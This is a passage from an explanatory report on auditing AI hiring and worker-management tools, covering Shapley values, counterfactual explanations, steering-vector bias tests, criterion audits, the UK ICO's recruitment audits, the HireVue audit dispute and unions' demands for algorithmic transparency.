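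These results weaken the case for inside access to simple scoring models. But Liu and Yang planted large flaws and told participants what kinds of problem to look for. Their models also took only 25 named inputs, so an auditor could vary each in turn, which is impossible with the full text of a résumé. Neither experiment tested what auditors gain from seeing training data or records of use, the kinds of access for which the argument seems strongest.

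### Leaks and trade secrets

A vendor may fear that an auditor will leak the model or pass its design to a competitor. Casper and colleagues answer that companies in other industries already manage this risk, and they propose three kinds of safeguard.

The technical safeguard against leaks is an interface that lets auditors run analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the parameters. In one version, the auditor develops the analysis on a mock model with mock data, and the company then runs it on the real model and data. The physical safeguard is a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. The legal safeguards come from financial auditing, where auditors sign confidentiality terms and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues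 also note that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes similar arrangements, including "clean teams" of people who see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions.

The technical safeguard is unfinished. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure, and that an auditor could reconstruct the model's parameters from some combinations of results. A hiring audit also involves applicants' personal data, which the vendor or employer would have to protect separately.

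Safeguards against leaks don't give a company a reason to cooperate. An audit can expose poor performance and lead to lawsuits, so Casper and colleagues expect companies to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. At least one hiring vendor, pymetrics, has let academics audit its source code, but in 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* described most third-party evaluations as working from outside the system. Casper and colleagues want every audit report to state what access the auditor had. They call greater access "necessary but not sufficient", since an auditor who sees everything can still be careless or beholden to the client.

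### Models that people can read

Models are easiest to inspect when their developers keep them simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls such models interpretable. One example is a list of three rules about age and past crimes. It predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that takes more than 130 factors.

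A richer example is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) presented in *InterpretML*. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve for one input, such as years of experience. The model looks up the applicant's value on every curve and adds the results to a starting value, β₀. The function g links that sum to the predicted probability, E[y]. If the starting value is 0.2, experience adds 0.5, a career gap subtracts 0.9 and distance from the site subtracts 0.3, the sum is −0.5, which the usual logistic function converts to a probability of 38%. Without the gap penalty, the sum would be 0.4 and the probability 60%. An auditor can read this penalty off the career gap curve and see how it grows with each extra month.

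An expert who can read the model directly sees exactly how it works, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong. Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations can't match the model everywhere, because an explanation that did would be a copy of the model. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the person reading it doesn't know whether their case is in the other 10%.

Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate, arguing that there is often no significant difference when the data is orderly and the inputs are meaningful. This may hold for a courier's delivery record, but the text of a résumé isn't orderly data, and a vendor would struggle to charge for a model with only three rules. Interpretable models can be messy too. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the AI auditor listed an average of 22.5 problems per attempt for explainable boosting machines and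 1.5 for a plainer statistical model. Most of the problems were steps in the curves, many of them tiny, which explainable boosting machines produce because of how they are built.

### Shapley values

If a model is too complicated to read, an auditor can use Shapley values to estimate how much each input contributed to one person's score. These values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to models under the name SHAP. It treated the inputs as players and the difference between a person's score and the average score as the profit.

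Suppose a hiring tool's average score is 0.50, and it gives 0.20 to an applicant who has an employment gap and lives far from the site. An auditor who knew only about the gap would expect a score of 0.40, and one who knew only about the distance would expect 0.45. Each input's contribution depends on which one the auditor learns first, so the method averages its contribution over both orders.

| Order | Contribution of the gap | Contribution of distance |
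|---|---|---|
| Gap first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| Distance first | 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25 | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.125 |

The two averages add up to −0.30, the whole fall from 0.50 to 0.20. For any number of inputs n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score by adding up contributions, only this one combines three properties: the contributions add up to the score, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's contribution never shrinks when the model changes to rely on it more.

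Taken separately, the gap and the distance lower the expected score by 0.10 and 0.05, but together they lower it by 0.30. Half of the fall therefore comes from the combination, and the method splits that half evenly between the two inputs. This gives the gap a contribution of 0.175, but if the tool ignored the gap, the applicant's expected score would rise by 0.25, to 0.45. Because the two contributions are easy to misread, an auditor should also look at the four original numbers.

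Two inputs give four sets to evaluate, but 20 give more than a million. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample, or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 such algorithms. Many need only queries to the model, so an auditor who knows the inputs and has a sample of typical applicants doesn't strictly need inside access. The shortcuts are much faster, and some are exact for the chosen sample, but they require access to the model's structure.

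The auditor must also decide how to fill in an input that is treated as unknown. The marginal method draws values at random from other people, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. The conditional method draws only values that fit what is already known about the person. Suppose a model never receives an applicant's sex and gives 0.60 to people without a career gap and 0.40 to people with one. Half of the applicants are women, and 40% of the women but only 10% of the men have a gap, so the average score is 0.55. A woman with a gap scores 0.40, which is 0.15 below average. The marginal method assigns all of that difference to the gap and none to her sex. Under the conditional method, knowing only that she is a woman lowers the expected score to 0.52, because more women have gaps. Averaging over the two orders in which her sex and the gap can be revealed gives −0.015 for her sex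 and −0.135 for the gap.

Chen and colleagues explain that marginal Shapley values describe what the model computes, while conditional Shapley values can reveal that it relies on a protected trait through correlated inputs. An auditor looking for such proxies would want to compute both, though conditional values are much harder to estimate. A report that gives only "the Shapley value for sex" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which kind was used.

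### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have altered the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank telling someone that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. To find such a change, a program searches for an altered person x′ who minimises

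λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In the first term, f(x′) is the altered person's score and y′ is the score needed. The second term, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered person is from the real one. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Because incomes and ages have different scales, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people. They also use a distance that favours changing a few inputs over changing many slightly.

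A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. Even this model had 941 weights. It gave a below-average prediction for one Black student with a test score of 28. According to a counterfactual explanation, the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. The model therefore treated that student differently because of race.

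An explanation that leaves out race does not prove that the model ignores it. In the same experiment, the final counterfactuals for white students never changed their race, although the network was clearly using it. The counterfactuals also depend on how distance is measured. Before Wachter and colleagues adjusted the measure for scale, the program proposed grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which no student could have. They therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals for each decision.

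It is possible to search for a change that would give an applicant a different result using queries alone, but gradients make the search much more efficient. The applicant needs no technical knowledge to use the answer, but an auditor learns only about one person and one way to change the result.

### A language model's internal representations

These methods need inputs that someone can name, such as the length of an employment gap in months. A language model that reads a whole résumé has no separate input for gender, but it may infer gender from first names, hobbies or adjectives. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that numerical representations of professional biographies encode gender in ways that affect later predictions.

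Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, look for that information in the activations and change it there. Their method has six steps:

1. Describe who uses the model, for what decision, and what goes in and comes out.
2. State a requirement, for example that gender must not affect the answer.
3. Write test cases and remove any explicit mention of gender.
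4. Give the model a separate set of gendered sentences and compute the direction in its activations that runs from masculine to feminine. This direction is the steering vector.
5. For each test case, set the activations to a neutral point, push them along the vector by varying amounts, and record the answers.
6. Fit a line to the answers. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender, which the auditor compares with a limit set in advance.

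Step 5 changes the original activations h to h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where v is the steering vector. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any gender signal the case already carried, and λ ranges from −1 to 1.

Cyberey and colleagues compared ordinary outside tests with an internal test, which changes the signal for race or gender inside the model. They used small open models in simulated court, credit, university admission and medical decisions. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender of a loan applicant moved the predicted risk of bad credit by less than one percentage point, while the internal test found a bias of about five points against men. For Saul-7B, a legal model, conviction rates differed by about three points when the researchers compared defendants' dialects, and by about 20 points when they changed the race signal inside the model. Both methods mostly found little bias in admissions and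 medicine, which suggests that the internal test doesn't find bias in every case.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. When Cyberey and colleagues computed the race vector from different texts, the figure for Saul-7B fell from about 20 points to under five, though the direction stayed the same. Stating the defendant's race explicitly produced a gap of about 15 points the other way. An auditor would therefore need to know which cues real cases contain before predicting which defendants the model would disadvantage. The internal test shows that the model's answer can depend on race, but measuring how often it does requires outside tests with realistic cases.

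### From an explanation to a finding

Each of these methods produces a suspicion, which the auditor has to confirm another way before reporting it as a risk. In an experiment by Liu and Yang, GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that they could check, and 60% of those reports failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real that was small or applied only to some patients, but 15% of all the checkable reports matched nothing that Liu and Yang could find in the model.

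The employment gap that lowered the applicant's score by 0.175 may be a stand-in for sex. The auditor first checks whether gaps are more common among the women who applied, then changes only the gap in copies of real applications to confirm that it affects the score. Next, the auditor gives every applicant the same value for gaps, scores them all again and recalculates the selection rates. The tool in the earlier example advanced 380 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, an impact ratio of 0.76. If it now advances 470 women and 505 men, the ratio is 0.93, so the treatment of gaps accounts for most of the disparity. A matched test like the one by Gao and colleagues, which changes only the names, can show whether the model also reacts to sex in other ways.

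The wording of this finding matters. Rudin describes how the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may depend on race only indirectly, through its correlation with age and criminal history. The auditor in the example can report that the penalty for gaps lowers women's selection rate, which may be unlawful whether or not sex is an input to the model.

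When an explanation gives weight to an input that seems irrelevant, the explanation itself may be wrong. *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes a simple model for which SHAP gives substantial credit to an input that has no effect on the output. The auditor should change only the suspect input in a few hundred applications. If no score changes, the input probably has no effect. If scores do change, the auditor needs a version of the model trained without the input, to compare how well the two versions predict performance at work. Distance from the site might improve the predictions, if people who live nearby tend to stay longer, but a résumé's file format almost certainly wouldn't.

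Counterfactuals are good for finding data errors. If an applicant learns that a gap of two months instead of fourteen would have led to an interview, they can say at once whether the fourteen is wrong. The auditor then checks the applicant's documents, corrects the entry and scores the application again. This settles one complaint, but to report a wider risk, the auditor has to draw a random sample of records and measure how often they are wrong. Rudin calculates that if people mistype even 1% of the entries for COMPAS, more than half of the questionnaires will contain a mistake.

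A rule that penalises sick leave can be hard to spot, because the system's explanation will probably list "days absent" without the reason for the absence. The auditor checks the code or documentation to see which absences count, then submits two records that are identical except that one has ten days of sick leave and the other has ten days of annual leave. If only the first loses points, the rule penalises sick leave. If both lose the same number, the rule penalises all absence, and the auditor should check whether people with long illnesses lose the most. The auditor also has to find out what the lost points lead to, because a rule that makes someone lose a bonus or a job is more serious than one that changes a figure on a dashboard.

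### Explaining disparities one decision at a time

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes to automate part of this work for applicant tracking systems, the software with which employers store, score and filter applications. The auditor divides the inputs into legitimate qualifications and protected traits, together with their close stand-ins. The program scores each applicant twice, once as they are and once with the protected inputs set to the values of the privileged group. The shift is

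Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

where s(x) is the real score and s(x′) the altered one. If the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off, the program flags the decision for a person to review. It also fits a simple linear copy of the scoring system, from which it lists how many points each protected input contributed. The shift and the flag need only two queries per applicant.

Barach tested the method on two public datasets, neither of which records hiring decisions. The first contained census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for advancing to the next round. The second contained COMPAS risk assessments. Barach also trained the audited systems, which were ordinary statistical models that took protected traits directly as inputs. On the census data, the protected inputs changed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. Only 0.9% of the decisions were rejections that would have become acceptances.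 The other changed decisions were acceptances that would have become rejections, which is odd if the altered values are meant to represent a privileged group.

The headline accuracy is less meaningful than it seems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Barach reports 0.963 for detecting changed decisions by the size of the shift, and 0.672 for flagging members of disadvantaged groups. But the shift is calculated from the same two scores that determine whether a decision changed, so a program with both scores can identify every changed decision directly. Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts finds 55% of the wrongly rejected people. Listing the rejections that became acceptances would find all of them in less than 1% of the decisions.

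An earlier version of the method ranked decisions by the share of the explanation that came from protected inputs, but it scored 0.265, which is worse than guessing. Protected inputs can dominate the explanation for someone so far below the cut-off that they would have been rejected anyway. An auditor who ranks cases by Shapley values without looking at the cut-off could make the same mistake.

The itemised explanations are also incomplete. One rejected applicant scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 with the protected inputs changed, a shift of about 38 points. The three listed factors (being female, age and minority race) account for only 21.5 points. The simplified copy probably doesn't match the real scoring system closely enough to explain the rest.

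In an audit of a real hiring tool, the result would depend mostly on how the auditor classified the inputs. Many vendors leave out sex and race, so the auditor would have nothing to change unless they had already identified the inputs that stand in for those traits. Barach counted education and working hours as legitimate, although both are correlated with protected traits in the census data. Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8, and Barach attributes the remaining disparity to those correlations.

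## The case for relying on an independent auditor's verdict

To work out how a penalty for career gaps affects women, a person needs the model, the applicants' records and some knowledge of statistics. Rejected applicants rarely have any of these, and a vendor won't give its model to thousands of strangers. The third camp would therefore have a qualified outsider examine the system in confidence and publish a verdict, as financial auditors do. Shareholders rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without reading its invoices. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, such an audit can replace an explanation, because the auditor investigates the system instead of relying on the company to explain it.

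### Why companies want to disclose less

Vendors worry first about trade secrets, but they will sometimes share information privately. In Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*, barristers noted that the UK's data protection regulator had learned information from vendors that the industry "generally jealously guarded".

Vendors can also argue that applicants would game a tool they understood. Brookings mentions two companies, JobScan and VMock, that use algorithms to improve how other algorithms rate résumés. If a vendor revealed that its tool gives points for the phrase "project management", such services could add it to every résumé, and the phrase would no longer distinguish applicants. The argument is weaker for qualifications that are hard to fake, such as a licence the employer checks. It hardly applies to a courier who learns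 that late deliveries lower the score and starts delivering on time.

Protecting applicants' personal data is a better reason for confidentiality. The records used in an audit include applicants' sex and ethnicity, which they never agreed to have published. Replacing their names with codes doesn't solve this, because UK data protection law still covers the coded records.

The last reason is that relying on an auditor can save employers money. Most of the vendors that the UK regulator audited had built one central model and supplied it to all their customers, so one audit of that model could serve hundreds of employers that would otherwise each need an expert. The saving shrinks if employers choose their own settings, because a tool that is fair with one cut-off score may not be fair with another.

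Even together, these reasons don't justify withholding as much as companies often do. A vendor could tell applicants that a tool exists, what data it takes, and how it performed in a bias test without revealing the formula or anyone else's record.

### How a criterion audit works

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, set out a procedure called a criterion audit, modelled on financial auditing. They all work for BABL AI, which sells audits and has used this procedure since 2022 under New York City's law on hiring tools. In a criterion audit, an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another standard. The criteria and at least part of the result must be public, and the auditors need standardised training and accreditation.

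The auditor first defines the scope of the audit, using a questionnaire or interviews to find out what the system does and where it is used in the hiring process. This would mean deciding whether "the tool" is only the scoring model or also the filter that removes people without a work permit before the model scores them.

The criteria come next. Each is a condition the auditor can check against evidence, and the system must satisfy all of them. Lam and colleagues wrote 14 for the New York law, although the law explicitly requires only the calculation of impact ratios. They added the rest because they doubt that anyone can judge those ratios without knowing how the company produced them.

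| Part | What the company has to show | Evidence the auditor might see |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on groups (8 criteria) | Which tool and data it tested, what counts as selection, the impact ratios, and whether the gaps are statistically significant | The dataset and the calculations |
| Governance (3 criteria) | Somebody is accountable for the risk of bias, has defined duties and has carried them out | The charter of a risk committee, or interviews with its members |
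| Risk assessment (3 criteria) | The company has identified the risks of bias and evaluated them properly | The assessment, and an interview with the people who wrote it |

The company then submits its evidence, and the auditor forms a first opinion on each criterion. Much of this requires judgement. For example, a company has to decide whether an applicant counts as selected when the tool recommends them, when they get an interview or when they get the job, and it has to justify that choice.

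What an auditor learns from one of the three parts of the audit can also help with the others. Lam and colleagues describe a company that notes in its risk assessment that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. Suppose the tool recommends 2,000 of 5,000 women and 2,000 of 5,000 men. The impact ratio is 1, so an auditor who read only the calculations would pass the tool. But if the first pages show 200 of those women and 300 of those men, the ratio for appearing there is 0.04 ÷ 0.06, or 0.67.

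The next step is testing, which either the auditor or the company can do. Under "direct assessment", the auditor tests the model. Under "indirect verification", which Lam and colleagues prefer, the company tests it and the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation or by reading the system's logs. They argue that this is cheaper on a large scale, and that auditors who run the tests themselves would be judging their own work. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. Direct assessment also seems safer if a company chooses favourable data, because repeating a calculation on those data would only reproduce the favourable result.

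Finally, the auditor publishes a report that states whether the system met each criterion and gives the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may see the report beforehand to correct factual errors. The system then gets a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

### The UK regulator's audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. The companies agreed to take part. Their tools searched databases for potential candidates, scored applications, or assessed people through games or interviews. The ICO left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, such as those that detect emotions in video interviews. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes how its staff read policies, design documents and system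 specifications and interviewed technical and compliance staff. The report lists no tests that the ICO itself ran on the models, so the audits were closer to indirect verification than to direct assessment.

Many vendors monitored bias, often with the four-fifths rule. But several guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, usually from their names, and generally couldn't show the guesses were accurate enough to reveal bias. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. One vendor launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, relying on the tool being "at least better than random".

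Other findings had little to do with the models. One company said it kept candidates' profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever a profile changed, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. Another company's privacy policy referred applicants to the employer's policy, which referred them back. A third had made several significant changes to its tool since 2019 without reviewing its data protection impact assessments, the documents in which a company weighs the risks to people's privacy. An outsider submitting test résumés would probably have missed the indefinite storage and the outdated assessments.

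The ICO also found that most vendors had a person check at least a sample of the outputs, but where this wasn't a formal stage, the reviewers typically had no training and worked inconsistently. One vendor relied on recruiters to report unsuitable suggestions but hadn't told them to or given them a way to do it.

The ICO made 296 recommendations. It told vendors to test regularly for bias and inaccuracy, to stop relying on inferred characteristics, to collect less data and to explain to candidates how the AI uses their information. It told employers to ask for the test results before using a tool. The companies fully accepted 97% of the recommendations and partly accepted the rest.

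How much the companies then changed is less clear. In its news release, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that they implemented the recommended actions. But according to its full report, the ICO followed up only with companies that had significant outstanding problems, and it confirmed that these had "undertaken work towards" implementing the recommendations.

The report also doesn't name the companies. Each received its own audit report, while the public got a summary with case studies about an "Organisation A". Confidentiality probably helped the ICO get the companies' consent, but an employer choosing between two vendors can't tell whether either is the one that kept profiles indefinitely. A criterion audit would at least produce a public verdict on a particular system.

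The ICO has since spoken to more than 30 employers, between March 2025 and January 2026. *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concludes that many employers using automated recruitment probably let software make decisions without meaningful human involvement. The vendors audited in 2024 had designed their tools only to support human decisions. An auditor who checks a vendor's design documents could therefore approve a tool as an aid to recruiters, while an employer uses it to reject people whose applications no recruiter has looked at. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, many employers also hadn't fully assessed whether their process was fair, although a few regularly reviewed the outcomes for bias. The ICO found weak safeguards, but it did not audit these employers or examine what happened to applicants, so its findings do not prove harm.

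The ICO gave the employers a deadline for improvements, and 16 have agreed to act, according to its *Next steps*. It also consulted on new guidance about automated decisions until 29 May 2026 (ICO, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, 2026). In *AI and recruitment*, a note from the summer of 2026, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later that year and a statutory code of practice after that. In the EU, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

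### Who pays, who sets the scope and who publishes

Unlike regulators, most auditors compete for clients. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the audited company, or if the company pays it only under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. They accept payment under these safeguards because it is the norm in financial auditing. The risk is that a company may look for the auditor most likely to give a favourable opinion, which accountants call opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues warn that little stops AI auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and that an audit firm with stricter rules than its competitors takes a business risk. Lam and colleagues sell audits in this market themselves, so they have no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

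Possible safeguards include banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, making auditors legally liable for false assurance, and having the government choose the auditor. New York City bars anyone who helped build or use a tool from auditing it, but Lam and colleagues fear that auditors will do only the minimum the rules require.

An audit's scope matters as much as who pays for it. The ICO covered the same subjects at every company, which made the results comparable. If the client sets the scope, it can submit its best product, and an honest auditor may then reach a correct verdict about a product few applicants encounter.

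The client may also control publication. Confidentiality agreements often keep the results of AI audits private, according to Lam and colleagues. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) that she had declined audits when companies demanded to review them before release. The criterion audit allows such a review, but limits it to factual errors and important omissions. That limit may be hard to enforce when the client is paying for the audit.

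### The dispute over HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that scores video interviews and games. In April and May 2020, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), audited one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. The software scored each candidate in eight areas, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

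ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the audit process "an extended conversation". ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked people how the tool could fail and what that would mean for them. The people it asked included HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA then ranked their concerns and agreed on remedies with HireVue.

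ORCAA's audit found that HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue started scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA's report doesn't give the scores those candidates then received, so a reader can't tell whether the change helped them.

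The report says HireVue would withhold an assessment only if the gap between groups was both large and statistically significant. In the earlier example of a tool that advances 38 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the gap is large but not significant. HireVue could have released that assessment with a recommendation not to use it to reject anyone. ORCAA also says that the scores match those of trained human reviewers or psychometric tests, but its published answer gives no figures.

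The dispute began when the results came out in January 2021. HireVue's press release (2021) accurately quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But it called the audited assessment "a representative use case", while ORCAA had written that the assessment was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business and that this "was not a comprehensive audit". ORCAA had let HireVue choose the case, though it encouraged the company to pick a challenging one. It had also accepted HireVue's word that the remedies were under way.

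HireVue announced in the same release that it had removed facial analysis from its new assessments. It said the removal and the audit were independent, and ORCAA's report confirms that the removal began before the audit. Older assessments kept the feature until their annual review. In Fast Company, Brookings researcher Alex Engler (2021) accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit, which he said had "supposedly exonerated its algorithms from bias".

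Readers could compare the release with the report, but HireVue made this harder than necessary. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could see the eight pages. Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, sent readers to HireVue to download the report, and O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. So the client distributed and publicised the report, while the auditor stayed silent about how the client described her work. A rule that auditors publish their own reports, and may correct a client in public, would have fixed most of this, though it would not have made the audit any broader.

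### Audit-washing and the replies to it

Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses a weak audit to gain credit it hasn't earned. The German Marshall Fund warns that such an audit can be worse than none, because it may be used to excuse the harm it was meant to prevent. The ICO found a vendor that had never tested its candidate search for bias itself and relied instead on an outside firm, which used only artificial data. The same vendor let recruiters filter candidates by their gender and ethnicity, which it had guessed. Even so, it could truthfully have told customers that an outside firm had tested its tool for adverse impact.

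Fixing the audit criteria in advance keeps a company from choosing an easy test. The German Marshall Fund cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google in privacy cases during the same period. Assessments of this kind measure a company against its own goals instead of the public ones used in a criterion audit.

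But the criteria can't be better than the law or standard behind them. New York's law requires the employer to have the tool audited and publish a summary, but it doesn't require the tool to pass. Companies may also try to influence the criteria, or study them to find out how to pass. And criteria narrow enough to leave no room for argument can reduce the audit to a checklist.

Another reply is accreditation, which would let a professional body exclude auditors who sell easy passes. This addresses opinion shopping directly, but it wouldn't have changed the outcome of Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit. According to the German Marshall Fund, those auditors were independent and wrote a highly critical 89-page report. Facebook then said it would not make every change they called for, and nobody could compel it to. An audit needs somebody with the power to act on a bad result, whether a regulator,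 a court or a customer who can refuse to buy.

### Standards for auditors in 2026

Financial auditors have licences, detailed standards and regulators who can punish them. AI auditors started with almost none of this. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier argued that without standards, the reports on the hiring vendors HireVue and pymetrics were "a consulting gig" and not audits. Carrier runs ForHumanity, which offers a certification course for AI auditors.

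By 2024, several organisations offered training, and standards bodies had published sets of criteria. Lam and colleagues found that the industry had not widely adopted the criteria and that auditors still learned mostly on the job. They also found no agreed equivalent of the four types of opinion a financial auditor can give, so a "pass" might mean different things from different firms.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. These certificates cover how a company organises its AI work, so a certified vendor could still sell a tool that fails the four-fifths rule. As of 2026, auditors of hiring tools still appear to have no licence comparable to a financial auditor's. The UK's planned code may give auditors firmer criteria, but it covers the use of automated decisions, not auditors' qualifications.

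In the United States, the planned repeal of part of the Uniform Guidelines affects auditors too. Lam and colleagues require a company's significance tests to satisfy the Guidelines, and HireVue used the Guidelines to decide which assessments to release.

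## The case for transparency to workers themselves

An auditor's report describes a system as it was during the audit. A courier whose account stops working on a Friday evening needs to know why before losing the weekend's shifts. The fourth camp would therefore give information to the workers the software manages, and to the unions and experts they choose. This camp includes Privacy International, the Institute for the Future of Work (a British research body), Christina Colclough (a consultant who advises unions on technology), and many unions.

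### What workers know

Workers lose money when a system is wrong, so they have the strongest reason to keep checking it after an auditor's contract has ended. They also know the job. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) showed 15 Uber drivers a graph with two lines for hourly pay. One line counted only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, as Uber does. The other also counted time spent waiting for the next job, and a driver called it "the real line". From 2020 to 2024, pay averaged £15.98 an hour with waiting time included, against £29.46 by Uber's definition. An auditor who used Uber's definition would have reported a figure that was 84% too high in the drivers' eyes.

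The Institute for the Future of Work's *Should workers audit the algorithms which make decisions about them at work?* (2021) argues that many statistical tools that promise to find and correct bias don't comply with UK equality law or say which definition of fairness they use. These tools also give workers no way to report effects that the tools don't measure. The institute adds that workers get no say in trade-offs, for example between a fairer score and one that needs more data about them.

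In a post for ETI, an alliance of companies, unions and charities, Colclough argues that companies risk approving highly discriminatory systems if they leave shop stewards out of their audits. Colclough also says that none of the new audits include workers. This is too sweeping, since ORCAA consulted groups representing job candidates about HireVue's assessment. But asking people about their concerns gives them much less influence over an audit than letting them decide what to test.

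Unions want transparency mostly because it would help them bargain. A union that wants to change how couriers are scored needs the scoring rule, rather than just the reasons a courier needs to appeal against a low score. Privacy International argues that if every worker on a platform received the same information, they could see how the company manages them as a group and bargain over it. Valmassoi, in *Accessing the algorithm to build union power*, interviews an official of a Palermo union that used legal action for this purpose, after a court ordered Glovo in June 2023 to disclose how its algorithm allocates work.

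Information is also useful after bargaining ends. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research studied collective agreements for drivers and couriers in Austria, France and Spain, and used workers' own data to check whether platforms were keeping some of the terms. But most of the agreements didn't regulate how platforms use workers' data, and the agreements had done little for workers' incomes.

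All of this applies better to couriers and employees than to job applicants, who usually don't know one another and have no union to take up their case.

### Privacy International's demands

Privacy International (2025) launched its campaign on 21 January 2025 with the support of 12 organisations. It recommends that every employer that manages people with algorithms keep a public register of those algorithms, explain individual decisions, and let workers test the systems.

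The register would cover any algorithm that influences access to work, pay, hours, evaluation or dismissal. For each one, Privacy International wants the company to publish, in plain language:

- what the algorithm is for, why the company preferred it to other options, what kind of logic it uses and what data trained it
- which inputs it takes, where they come from, how the company checks them, and how much each one matters
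- whether its output decides or only advises, who can overrule it, what training those people have and how long they get for a review
- who built it and who updates it, with a log of the changes
- whether the company consulted workers, and its impact assessments, which it could redact only if it gave reasons

Much of this information is about the people around the model. In one of Privacy International's invented examples, a program flags workers whose ratings and efficiency fall below a threshold, and a person then decides whether to end the contract. According to the entry, ten trained staff make these decisions and overturn 10% of the cases. That figure is useful because if it were close to zero, workers could reasonably suspect that the staff were approving whatever the program flagged. It doesn't show that the other 90% of the decisions were right.

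The second demand is that the company explain every decision. It would say whether the decision was fully automated, supported by an algorithm or made without one, which data were decisive, what change would have led to a different result, and how to reach a human who can review it. Privacy International also wants the worker to have some context. For example, a driver suspended for faking a GPS position should learn whether other drivers also had technical problems with the app's location data. A Shapley value or a counterfactual for that one driver couldn't show this, because the evidence for the most likely innocent explanation is in other drivers' records.

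In its example of bad practice, a fraud-detection program rates a driver as a medium risk after four failed trips and as a high risk after three more. He learns by text message that he is above the local threshold and what percentage of workers share his category, but not which trips counted or how to dispute them.

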